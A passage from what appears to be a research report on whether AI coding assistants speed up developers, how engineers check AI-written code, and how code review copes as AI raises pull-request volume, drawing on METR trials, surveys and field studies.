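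Lijo builds a simple model of this. A tool's output is flawed with probability *q*, and the chance of finding a flaw within *V* minutes of checking is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. A flaw costs *R* minutes to repair if the worker finds it and *c* minutes later on if it gets through. The total cost is lowest when the worker checks for

V = κ ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R)

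and q† is the error rate below which checking costs more time than it saves. But workers don't know *q*, so they choose *V* according to what they believe it to be.

The table applies the model to a tool that is wrong one time in five. It uses Lijo's example values of 5 minutes to find a flaw, 10 to repair it and 600 to deal with one that gets through.

| Minutes per output | Engineer who knows the tool is wrong 20% of the time | Engineer who thinks it is wrong 2% of the time |
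|---|---|---|
| Checking | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Repairs | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Later cost of missed flaws | 5.1 | 50.8 |
| Total | 22.8 | 56.3 |

The engineer who over-trusts the tool appears to save 12 minutes per output but loses more than 33 once later delays are counted. In the same model, believing a tool to be ten times worse than it is wastes about 7 minutes, so under-trust is the smaller mistake. These results depend on how much time a missed flaw wastes. If it wastes 40 minutes instead of 600, as it might in a prototype, the two engineers' totals differ by about five seconds.

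Lijo tested the model on an AI reviewer, not on people. When Lijo correctly told the reviewer that 30% of the draft briefs contained a wrong figure, it caught every error. When Lijo told it that only 3% did, it looked up about seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and missed a wrong one in 22.5% of briefs. The reviewer's instructions stated the cost of checking and of errors, so the result is weak evidence about an engineer who has to guess both.

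The developers in METR's trial were careful, and three-quarters of them said they read every line of AI-generated code. A less careful team would probably have finished the same tasks faster. Over-trust can therefore inflate measured speed-ups as well as perceived ones, unless someone also counts the flaws that developers miss.

### A second trial that developers did not want to join

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including coding agents. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why it did not produce a reliable answer. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first trial. METR (2026) gives these estimates:

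| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals include zero, so neither group's result rules out that AI made no difference. METR still thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because the data may have left out the developers and tasks that AI helped most. More developers than before declined to take part because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave them less reason to accept that condition. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

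Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length and keeps four of them out of a trial. AI halves the time on those four and saves 5% on the other six. The trial would measure a 5% saving, but AI would save 23% across all ten tasks.

But developers held back the tasks on which they *believed* AI would help most, and the first trial gives reason to doubt such beliefs. If these beliefs are no better than guesses, the withheld tasks resemble the rest and the bias is small. TFD (2026) partly tested this using METR's data in a blog post, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. AI saved about 12% of the time on tasks where developers had forecast that it would save at least an hour, and about 5% on the others. The forecasts seem somewhat informative, though less so than the developers supposed. TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it made the difference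 larger, and gives no margin of error.

TFD also roughly adjusts for the missing data. It assumes that half of the tasks and developers were missing, and that AI would have helped them about as much as it helped the cases that benefited most in the trial. This raises the estimated saving from 6% to 20%. The higher figure is deliberately generous, and TFD does not present it as a best guess.

Developers' refusal to work without AI is also limited evidence that AI makes them faster. Most developers in the first trial kept using Cursor even though it had probably slowed them down, so people can prefer a tool for reasons other than speed.

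Coding agents also made it harder to measure time, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running and then struggled to say how long the first task had taken. Some were also less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. METR expects these problems to get worse as the tools improve, because fewer developers will agree to work without AI as they come to expect more from it. It therefore decided to change the design, and the options it is considering include shorter trials with better pay, fixed tasks that everyone does, and giving each developer AI for all of their tasks or for none.

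### Speed and value

Surveys can include people who won't work without AI. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and published the results in May. The respondents included software engineers, researchers, academics, founders and managers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked three differently worded questions about how much more value they produced with AI, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

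Speed here means how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and value means how much the work is worth to the person's team or employer. Speed can increase more than value when AI changes which tasks people do. METR gives the example of an academic who spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week building a website with AI. The site would have taken her 120 hours without AI, so her week's output would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, and she can truthfully report working 3.9 times as fast. But she would never have built the site without AI. If it is worth the same as four hours of her usual work, the value of her week has not changed.

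A manager who hears "three times as fast" and plans for three times the results is confusing speed with value, even if every respondent estimated the time correctly. The same mistake can also lead the manager to underestimate the gain when AI makes possible valuable work that nobody would otherwise have attempted.

There are also reasons to doubt the value figures. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group in the survey. METR offers four explanations:

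- They know about the gap between belief and measurement in the first trial, and have corrected their estimates towards the truth.
- They know about it and have corrected too far.
- They do different kinds of work.
- They have less freedom to switch to the tasks where AI helps most.

METR leans weakly towards the first explanation, which would mean that the other respondents overestimate their gains. The second would mean that METR's staff underestimate theirs. The survey provides no evidence for choosing between the two explanations.

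METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated the gain. Two others described their agents' work in ways that did not fit METR's own sense of what agents can do. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, but METR suspects that the gain was in speed or quantity, not value. METR had too little information about the other two. The most extreme answers in any survey are the most likely to be exaggerated, so this check is weak evidence about the people who answered "twice".

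Each respondent's answers to the different value questions tended to agree moderately well, but consistent answers can still be wrong. Looking back to March 2025, the median respondent estimated a gain in value of 1.3 times. That is close to what the developers in METR's first trial believed at the time, when AI was probably slowing them down. The survey covered different people doing different work, so its respondents may have been right. The sample was also unusual, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR suggests that AI companies, which survey their own staff about AI, should also ask managers or productivity researchers. Managers may be less attached to the tool than engineers are, but they also have to imagine the work without AI.

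Developers can also underestimate the time they save. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a trial of GitHub Copilot in which programmers wrote a simple web server. Those with Copilot finished in 56% less time but estimated the saving at about 35%. The task was small and self-contained, unlike the maintenance work in METR's trial. However, in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, a systematic review of studies on coding assistants and productivity, Wittig (2026) found that positive effects were more common in perceptions than in objective measurements.

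### Evidence on newer models

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) describes a small trial that gave everyone AI, which avoided the problem of developers refusing to work without it. Participants had eight hours to make a script for training an AI model run faster. METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

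This is good evidence that a better model can speed people up on a task of this kind, though the result comes from a pilot study that METR calls unpolished. The task also suits AI, because a script's running time is easy to measure and an agent can test its own ideas. Every participant used AI, so the trial didn't measure how much time either model saves compared with working without one.

In the first trial, self-reports were badly wrong among experts using early-2025 tools on code they knew well. This does not show that current tools slow people down. METR thinks developers were probably getting more of a speed-up by early 2026 than a year before, but says its data are only very weak evidence of how much more. An engineer who now feels twice as fast may well be faster, but the feeling is poor evidence of the size of the gain.

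## How engineers check code written by AI

How much time an assistant saves depends partly on how well the engineer checks its code. Studies of how engineers do this seem to conflict. When researchers watch programmers work, the programmers often accept AI-written code after reading little or none of it. In surveys, more programmers say they distrust these tools than trust them, and code reviewers say they hold AI-written code to a higher standard.

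The studies conflict partly because they measure different things. To show automation bias in the strict sense, a study must show that a programmer accepted wrong code from a tool despite evidence against it that the programmer could have used. Many studies record only that programmers accepted code quickly, which may be sensible when the code is usually right.

### Accepting code without examining it

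In *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) watched 14 developers, seven students and seven professionals, work on their own projects for an hour each. The developers used whichever AI tools they liked, most often ChatGPT, and thought aloud as they worked. The researchers then interviewed them for 15 to 20 minutes about what they had been trying to do.

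The researchers divided the recordings into 2,013 actions, each a step towards a single goal, such as running the program or pasting in a suggestion. Of these, 808 involved a language model. They then checked each action for signs of 15 categories of bias. They had worked with a cognitive psychologist to create these categories, selecting and grouping the 90 biases, from a list of 239, that could affect work with a language model. Two researchers assigned the categories based on what each developer did and said, and discussed them until they agreed.

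They coded 48.8% of all actions as biased. The share was 56.4% for actions that involved a language model and 43.7% for the rest. (The paper's abstract says that language-model actions make up 56.4% of the biased actions, but by the paper's own counts they make up 46%.)

The most common category in work with a language model, at 156 of the 808 actions, was "instant gratification", which means preferring a quick result despite likely problems later. One developer relied on ChatGPT without much trust, pasting in its code for the look of a website while "not sure" that it would work. The code overwrote the existing styles and broke the page, and the developer went back to ChatGPT to restore them.

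"Suggester preference" came second, with 102 actions. It means preferring a suggestion because it comes from an automated or more systematic source, without evidence that the source is better. The category includes automation bias and related tendencies such as deference to authority. One developer, who did not want to write the code for a web page, asked ChatGPT for a complete solution and pasted it in without review. When it failed, he did the same with another assistant, Phind, until a version ran without errors seven minutes later.

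That developer may have thought the assistants knew better than he did, or he may just have wanted to finish. An observer can't easily tell which, and the researchers put 40% of the biased actions in more than one category. The percentages therefore depend heavily on the researchers' judgement about what someone was thinking.

Zhou and colleagues also did not measure whether the code that developers accepted was wrong. Their closest measure was a count of reversals, which are actions that a developer later undid, redid or discarded. Developers reversed 29.8% of the language-model actions coded as biased and 29.5% of all language-model actions, so the bias label barely predicts which actions developers reversed. Reversals are a poor substitute for errors, though, because they miss flaws that developers never noticed.

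It is also unclear how much of the bias comes from AI. An earlier study of programmers working without language models classified 45.7% of their actions as biased, using an older list of ten categories. When Zhou and colleagues applied that list to their own recordings, they got 47.1%. Within their recordings, actions involving a language model were about 11 percentage points more likely than others to count as biased on the older list and about 13 points more likely on the new one, so the new categories did not create the gap. But developers may turn to a language model when they are stuck or in a hurry, and they would probably take more shortcuts then anyway. The statistical test also treats the 2,013 actions as independent, although they came from only 14 people and one hasty developer could contribute more than a hundred similar actions.

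Some of the biases led developers to use AI too little. One developer got a poor answer from ChatGPT about a bug, then dismissed a later, correct answer because it seemed to be "the same thing again".

Comparing AI assistants with human colleagues helps show whether programmers are unusually uncritical of AI. Welter, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots*, gave 19 computer science students at Saarland University 45 minutes to fill in missing functions in a small password manager. They randomly assigned 12 to work in pairs without AI and seven to work alone with GitHub Copilot while thinking aloud.

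The researchers divided the recordings into episodes in which a student tried to fill a gap in someone's knowledge, and noted how each episode ended. In some, the student accepted a contribution without fully understanding it, perhaps saying something like "Fine with me". The researchers call this ending "trust", but in this report's terms it is reliance. The share of episodes that ended this way was more than twice as high with Copilot as in pairs. But the pairs had about 35 episodes per session and the Copilot users 18, so the number of such endings per session may have been similar. The pairs also asked each other many short questions, which had no equivalent in the Copilot sessions.

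This difference may be due more to the tool than to attitudes to AI. At the time, Copilot mainly offered suggestions as the user typed, so students couldn't easily ask it why a line was there, as they could ask a partner. Errors also had no consequences for the students, which Welter and colleagues mention as a possible reason for the students' trust. One person classified the episodes, though four others checked a sample.

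Accepting a suggestion without much thought sometimes helped. Most students working with Copilot forgot the command that saves changes to the database, but Copilot often suggested it, and the students then realised they needed it in other functions too. Neither study measures automation bias in the strict sense, because neither recorded how often the accepted code was wrong.

### Accepting insecure code

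An older experiment comes closer. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people up to two hours for a set of short programming tasks with security risks. About 85% of the participants were students, and the rest were professionals. The researchers randomly assigned 33 of them to use an assistant built on Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, and the other 14 to work without AI. Everyone could search the web. Two researchers then rated the security of each answer without relying on the participants' own opinions.

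| Task | Secure, with AI | Secure, without AI | Insecure, with AI | Insecure, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% | 52% | 14% |
| Sign a message so that others can verify who sent it | 3% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Open a file only if it is in a permitted folder | 12% | 29% | 73% | 50% |
| Add a person to a database | 36% | 50% | 36% | 21% |
| Write a number with commas, in the language C | 21% | 14% | 33% | 43% |

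The remaining answers were partly secure, or the researchers could not classify them. For the database task, the paper's text reports that 7% of the answers written without AI were insecure, but its detailed results add up to 21%.

People with the assistant gave secure answers less often on four of the five tasks. The evidence is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests, because the group without AI was so small that each person accounts for seven percentage points. In a model that combines all the tasks and adjusts for experience, the difference narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.056). If the assistant had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 6% of the time.

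In the message-signing task, people accepted weak code. The assistant often used code libraries whose documentation warns that they are insecure. One participant got a working answer from it, fixed a missing line, wrote tests, saw them pass and submitted the result. The tests checked whether the code signed messages, but not whether it did so safely. This is close to automation bias in the strict sense, because the code was flawed and a web search would have turned up evidence against it. However, a participant who never looked for the warning did not knowingly discount it.

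On the file task, people who answered securely either already knew that a file path can be made to lead outside the permitted folder or learned this on the web. Perry and colleagues suggest that people with the assistant may have been less likely to search. If so, they missed the problem partly because they had an assistant that did not mention it, which would be an omission error.

On every task, people with the AI assistant rated their own answers as more secure, on average, than people without it rated theirs. Among people whose encryption code was insecure, the average rating was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it. People who trusted the assistant more also tended to do worse. On the file task, those with insecure answers rated their trust in it at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for those with secure answers. However, only four people with the assistant answered that task securely.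 Distrust may have made them check more carefully, or they may have known enough about security to see that the assistant's code was poor.

Other evidence from that period suggests a smaller effect. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues in which people writing C with an assistant produced 10% more security bugs than people without one. The one task on which Perry and colleagues saw no clear harm was also in C.

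Codex is far weaker than current models, so these numbers can't be applied to the tools of 2026. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 142 studies, still repeats the finding that developers with AI write less secure code and feel more confident about it. A new experiment with coding agents could turn out either way, because the agents probably make fewer of these mistakes but their users see less of the code as it takes shape. Retesting only the models would not settle this. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* also mentions a 2023 replication in which the share of insecure suggestions fell from 37% to 27%, but the replication did not test whether users caught the insecure ones.

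Anthropic's more recent experiment, in which most testers approved a dangerous command, fits the strict definition better because the evidence against the command was in the permission prompt. But the experiment tested whether people read such prompts, which is a different skill from catching a flaw in several hundred lines of code.

### What developers and reviewers say

In surveys, by contrast, many developers say they distrust AI tools. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) summarises more than 49,000 developers' answers to the question-and-answer site's annual survey. According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 46% distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it, including 3% who trusted it highly. ADTmag also gives 29% for trust, without explaining the difference. The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as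 Use Rises* (2025) reports that distrust was 31% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of developers using or planning to use AI tools rose from 76% to 84%, and 47% used them every day.

Experienced developers were especially wary, and 20% of them "highly" distrusted AI, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that the respondents chose to take part and so may not represent developers in general. They also answered in 2025, before the current models came out, and may have changed their minds since.

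Someone who says she distrusts a tool can still over-trust it. Suppose an engineer thinks her assistant gets 70% of its database code right, but the true figure is 50%. She would probably say in a survey that she distrusts the assistant, even though she overestimates its reliability. The survey question doesn't mention a task or an error rate, so the answers can't show whether anyone's trust matches the tool's reliability.

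Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 people with software development experience, most of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests written by AI. Each person answered matching questions about pull requests written by people and those written mainly by AI.

| Reviewer's answer | Written by a person | Written mainly by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with high or very high trust in the code | 52.7% | 15.5% |
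| Approves mainly after reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approves mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Blocks the change if part of it remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approves it anyway and records the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Rewrites some of the difficult logic to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |

Reviewers were more likely to run or inspect the tests for AI-written code than for other code (65% against 52%), but less likely to treat tests as sufficient reason to approve it. A possible explanation is that the AI could have repeated its own mistakes in the tests. Reviewers reported using an average of about three methods of checking in both cases, but the methods differed. For AI-written code, they reported relying less on explanations from whoever submitted it.

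Of the 158 people who said AI-written pull requests were harder to approve, 41% said the AI lacked knowledge of the wider project and 29% mentioned code that looks right but isn't. Unclear ownership, or not knowing who would answer for the code, was a reason to stop reviewing for 29% of respondents when AI wrote the code and 15% when a person did.

This is good evidence that many reviewers know about the problems with AI-written code and think they should check it carefully, but weaker evidence of what they do, because nobody in the study reviewed any code. Answering the two sets of questions together may have encouraged people to contrast their answers, and few professionals want to admit that they approve code they don't understand. Rahman and colleagues cite research on public projects in which many pull requests by AI agents received no human review.

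About a third of the respondents, however, gave AI-written pull requests at least as much initial trust as human-written ones, and half used the same main criterion for approving both. The questions concerned code that someone else had submitted. An engineer who has spent an hour working with an agent on her own change may judge the result less strictly than a reviewer who sees it for the first time.

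### Does it matter who seems to have written the code?

To test whether reviewers treat code differently when they think AI wrote it, researchers show people the same code with different labels saying who wrote it. Rahman and colleagues describe three such experiments, which had mixed results.

| Researchers | Participants | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 37 students | Whether the author of a pull request seemed to be a man, a woman or a machine | Participants accepted machine-labelled changes slightly less often |
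| Tang and colleagues | 28 students | Whether participants knew that a language model had written the code | Those who knew did more of some kinds of checking and performed better in some respects |
| Singh and colleagues | 385 developers | Whether a proposed revision carried a human or an AI label, and how complex the code was | The label had no statistically clear effect, but participants accepted more wrong revisions when the code was complex |

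The "machine" in Huang's experiment was an automated repair tool from before language models, so the result may reflect doubts that people no longer have. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes what appears to be Tang's experiment and reports that developers who knew AI had written the code searched and validated more, but found the work more mentally demanding.

Singh's experiment is the most relevant to automation bias, because the researchers knew which revisions were wrong and counted how often developers accepted them. They found no clear sign that an AI label made developers accept more or less wrong code. Developers should have accepted more if they defer to machines as such, and less if the distrust they express in surveys guides their decisions.

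This result doesn't rule out automation bias in daily work. Labeling code by its source doesn't recreate months of using a tool that usually works, or the temptation to accept an answer that saves an afternoon. Those may affect developers' judgment more than the belief that a machine wrote the code. A small effect of the label could also have gone undetected, or deference in some developers could have cancelled out suspicion in others.

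The effect of complexity fits other evidence better. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people missed far more errors when they had to apply a rule to spot them, and the developers in Singh's experiment also missed more when the code was harder to judge. People in both experiments seem to have accepted work when they couldn't easily find fault with it. Distrusting AI does not protect an engineer from this, because she still has to work out which line is wrong.

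Tang's and Singh's results can also both be right. Tang's participants had to validate and repair code, so extra searching could lead them to a better solution. Singh's had to accept or reject a single revision, so they had less opportunity to benefit from suspicion.

### Why engineers accept code from tools they distrust

Differences between individuals may explain some of the conflict between the studies. In the Stack Overflow survey, a third of respondents trusted AI tools, and they may do much of the uncritical accepting. The 14 developers that Zhou and colleagues watched also differed in how they used AI. Half handed over demanding work, such as debugging, and were more often too optimistic about the result, while the other half did that work themselves and more often stuck to their own ideas for too long. Beck, and Perry and colleagues, measured both attitudes and errors in the same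 people, and found that the more sceptical people tended to let fewer errors through.

An engineer can distrust a tool and still accept most of what it produces. Surveys measure trust in the tool in general, while an engineer at work decides about one suggestion at a time. Suppose she believes, correctly, that one suggestion in ten has a serious flaw. That is a good reason to distrust the tool, but any given suggestion is still 90% likely to be sound, and if it looks fine she has little reason to reject it. Each acceptance can therefore seem reasonable, but if she accepts ten in a row without checking, and the flaws occur independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one has a serious flaw.

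Checking also takes time, so engineers who express distrust in a survey may not always check. Rahman and colleagues asked what reviewers would do if they could not verify part of a change in the time available, and 44% said they would block the change if AI had written it, but a survey answer doesn't delay a release or annoy a colleague. The developer who pasted in styling code while unsure that it would work had doubts too, but running the code was quicker than reading it. This can be sensible for a prototype, but it is riskier when a flaw might not show up on the first run.

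Finally, reviewers can apply a stricter standard to AI-written code only if they know that AI wrote it. Tang's participants could not reliably recognise such code without help, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). A reviewer who honestly says that she checks AI-written code more strictly may therefore approve much of it by her ordinary standard. Failure to recognise AI-written code cannot explain why programmers accept code from an assistant they use themselves, since they know where it came from.

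Labeling AI-written code would help with this problem, but it has drawbacks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that engineers may treat declaring the use of AI as a substitute for testing. A single pull request may also combine a structure written by a person, functions and tests written by an agent, and later repairs by hand, so a label on the whole request doesn't show the reviewer which lines a person has already thought through.

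## Code review when there is more code than people can read

Even a reviewer who knows that AI wrote a change and intends to check it strictly needs time to do so. When coding assistants add pull requests faster than a team adds reviewers, each change gets less attention, even if the reviewers' trust in the tools has not increased.

### Fixed hours and rising volume

Suppose a team's reviewers spend 25 hours a week on 50 pull requests, or 30 minutes on each. If the number of pull requests rises to 2.09 times that level, an increase one company recorded, and the reviewers still have only 25 hours, they can spend about 14 minutes on each.

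Missed flaws increase faster than pull requests. This example assumes that one pull request in ten has a serious flaw and that a reviewer's chance of finding it in *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−V/15). The formula takes its form from Lijo's model of checking, with 15 minutes as the average time to find a flaw. All the numbers are illustrative except the 2.09.

| Per week | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 50 | 104.5 |
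| Minutes for each | 30 | 14.4 |
| Serious flaws submitted | 5 | 10.5 |
| Share of them that reviewers find | 86% | 62% |
| Serious flaws missed | 0.7 | 4.0 |

The team gets about twice as many pull requests and misses about six times as many flaws. Instead of looking at everything quickly, its reviewers could read 50 pull requests as carefully as before and approve the rest unread. If the flaws were spread evenly, they would then miss about six a week, which is more than they miss now. Reading selectively works better only if the 50 they choose contain more than about 70% of the flaws, so reviewers need to know which pull requests are likely to have them.

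This can happen without automation bias, because nobody in the example favours a machine's output. The reviewers may well distrust the code they rely on. But they may later come to trust the assistants more, because they now find 6.2 flaws per hundred pull requests instead of 8.6, which makes the assistants seem more reliable.

### A company that set out to double its output

The figure of 2.09 comes from a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software to other businesses. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, analysed its records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer emailed the engineers a "2x" mandate to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The target was also an incentive, but the volume alone was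 enough to change how the company reviewed code.

In the first four months of 2025, the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month. In April 2026 the average was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not have caused all of this increase. Comparing developers who used AI with those who didn't would not show how much it caused, because the early users were already opening far more pull requests before they started using it.

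The researchers therefore compared each developer's output before and after she started using AI, and adjusted for the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. For example, if a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 while those colleagues go from 20 to 24, her output has grown by a factor of 1.5 and theirs by 1.2. The researchers would attribute the remaining factor of 1.25 (1.5 ÷ 1.2) to AI, assuming that without it her output would have changed as theirs did.

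By this method, AI use had raised a developer's output to about 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI, and the rest of the gain built up with further use. He and colleagues are more confident that there was a gain than of its size. Developers chose when to start and how heavily to use AI, and a productive month could cause heavy use as well as result from it. Two stricter methods, which compare new users only with colleagues who had not yet started, give average effects of 14% and 18%, compared with 22% from the main method. Neither lower estimate is statistically significant by the usual standard, and the researchers argue that both methods understate an effect that grows with use.

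The size of the increase mattered more to reviewers than its cause. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers had not met the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. At these lengths, the reviewers in the example above would go from spending about 51 seconds on each line to about 14.

He and colleagues advise treating their results as an upper bound, not an industry average, because the company was unusually well suited to AI. It encouraged experiments and set no limit on spending, which reached $856 per developer per month for Claude Code alone. It also had many new projects. AI adoption was associated with a 44% rise in output in code repositories created since 2022. The rise in older repositories was only 12%, which could be due to chance. The upper bound is a judgement about the company's circumstances, not a calculated limit, and it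 applies only to the gain in output, so another company could gain less and still review its code worse.

### How the company's reviewers coped

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing grew to 1.5 times. The average reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Before the mandate | By April 2026 |
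|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

Reviewers were doing at least as much work as before. The share of pull requests that received a written comment fell from 39% to 21%, but there were 3.1 times as many pull requests, so the number with a comment rose to about 1.7 times its earlier level. The number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, as their share rose from 11% to 32%. The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, and approved about twice as many as before without comment.

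Overall waiting times fell in early 2026 because more changes bypassed human reviewers, but careful review did not get faster. Among pull requests with written comments, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge before the surge and more than about 73 hours in 2026.

The data give little support to the idea that the fall in human review also reflects growing trust in AI-written code. He et al. compared pull requests the company had labelled as AI-written with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the mandate, the AI-written ones were about as likely as the others to get a human review. They also drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merge. This is consistent with surveys in which reviewers say they check AI-written code more strictly. However, the labelled pull requests may also have been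 harder changes, which would attract more discussion whoever wrote them.

Trust may still have influenced the company's decision, late in the period, to start sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. The records don't show whether the person who judged this safe enough trusted the AI reviewer or just saw no other way to clear the queue.

### Whether quality held

If reviewers were missing more flaws, some of those flaws should have caused trouble after the merge. To check for this, He and colleagues looked at reverts, changes that undo an earlier change. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. The share that developers merged also changed little, from 91% to 85%, but this is a weaker measure of quality, because a company that reviews more leniently will merge more flawed code.

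The stable revert rate is some evidence that quality held. In the illustrative example, the flaws that get past review rise from 1.4 to 3.8 per hundred pull requests. If engineers notice and revert half of them, the revert rate nearly triples. For the rate to stay flat, engineers would have to notice and revert fewer than one in five. Otherwise, something else must have offset the weaker review, such as better code from the assistants or AI reviewers catching what people no longer did.

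How convincing this is depends on the type of flaw. A surge in obvious failures would probably have raised the revert rate, but a security hole that no attacker has found doesn't lead to a revert. Much of the new code was also only a few months old when the study ended. Because reverts come after the changes they undo, dividing them by a fast-growing number of pull requests understates their share.

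Engineers can also repair a flaw without reverting the change, and bug fixes increased faster than other work. He and colleagues estimate that AI use at its April 2026 level was associated with 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests per developer, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests of all kinds. Developers may have been clearing a backlog of old bugs or repairing new ones that AI had introduced, but the researchers couldn't tell which without the company's bug records.

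The researchers checked whether engineers had to fix their own AI-written changes. Within a week of merging one, engineers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other code. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so they were probably busier. The check covers only two weeks and only fixes by the same engineer, so it would miss flaws fixed later or by a colleague. The researchers conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. Their data include no measure of outages or security faults.

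### Problems that accumulate

Liu and colleagues tracked AI-written commits on GitHub and found that 22.7% of the problems in them remained, which gives some idea of what a revert count misses. In one project, Devin added a web request with no time limit in December 2024, so the program may wait forever if the other server doesn't answer. That line was still there when the researchers checked.

About 9% of the AI-written commits introduced at least one problem, with rates ranging from 7.5% for GitHub Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini. Even at a constant rate, more commits leave more problems in the code. The number of surviving problems grew from a few hundred in early 2025 to more than 100,000 by February 2026, while AI-written commits increased sharply. When the researchers checked 99 reported problems by hand, about 14% were false alarms, so these totals are somewhat too high.

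The study doesn't compare AI-written commits with unaided human code, but it counts the problems those commits removed as well as those they added. The commits removed slightly more code smells than they introduced (439,817 against 432,748), but introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed. Human commits might leave a similar balance, since anyone who adds features writes more code than they delete, so the result doesn't show that AI is worse at security than people are. The method also counts a problem as fixed if the commit only deleted the code that contained it. To find out whether AI makes the accumulation of problems worse, researchers would have to run the same checks on human commits to the same projects.

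### How reviewers describe the load

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads. They then surveyed 2,590 others there in July and August 2026. Of those who answered the question, 3.4 times as many agreed as disagreed that keeping up with reviews had been difficult. 56% said keeping up was harder than before AI-assisted coding, and 22% said it was easier.

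| What reviewers reported | Happens at least half the time | More often than before AI | Less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pull request was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| They felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| Their review was less thorough than they wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| They spent extra time on poorly explained changes | 34% | 42% | 25% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
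| The author could not explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

The third row is the most relevant here. These reviewers knew they were checking less thoroughly than they wanted to, so their approval did not come from confidence that the code was right. In the interviews, some blamed managers who assumed that faster coding meant faster delivery, and others blamed their colleagues. One reviewer said of code authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

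Interviewees also explained why it had become harder to choose what to read closely. Reviewers used to rely on the author's record, and one said he had checked less rigorously when he knew someone usually wrote working code. Now he can't tell how much of a change its author wrote or read, so he feels he has to treat every pull request like an intern's. He has lost much of the information he would use to choose the 50 careful reviews in the example.

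Reviewers reported some improvement in descriptions, with 47% saying they lacked necessary context less often than before and 20% saying this happened more often. There was no overall difference in how often code changes lacked evidence of testing. About 9% of the people invited took part, and those with complaints may have been more likely to answer. All the comparisons with the past also rely on memory.

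Of the reviewers, 82% had used AI for reviewing, and most respondents said that it had made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%). Yet Newman and colleagues found no link between using AI for review and having less difficulty keeping up. People who had used it reported slightly more difficulty. The most likely reason is that people with too much to review turn to AI for help, as some interviewees said they had. AI review evidently hadn't solved the problem of volume, but it may still have helped, since a survey at one point in time can't show how much difficulty reviewers would have had without it.

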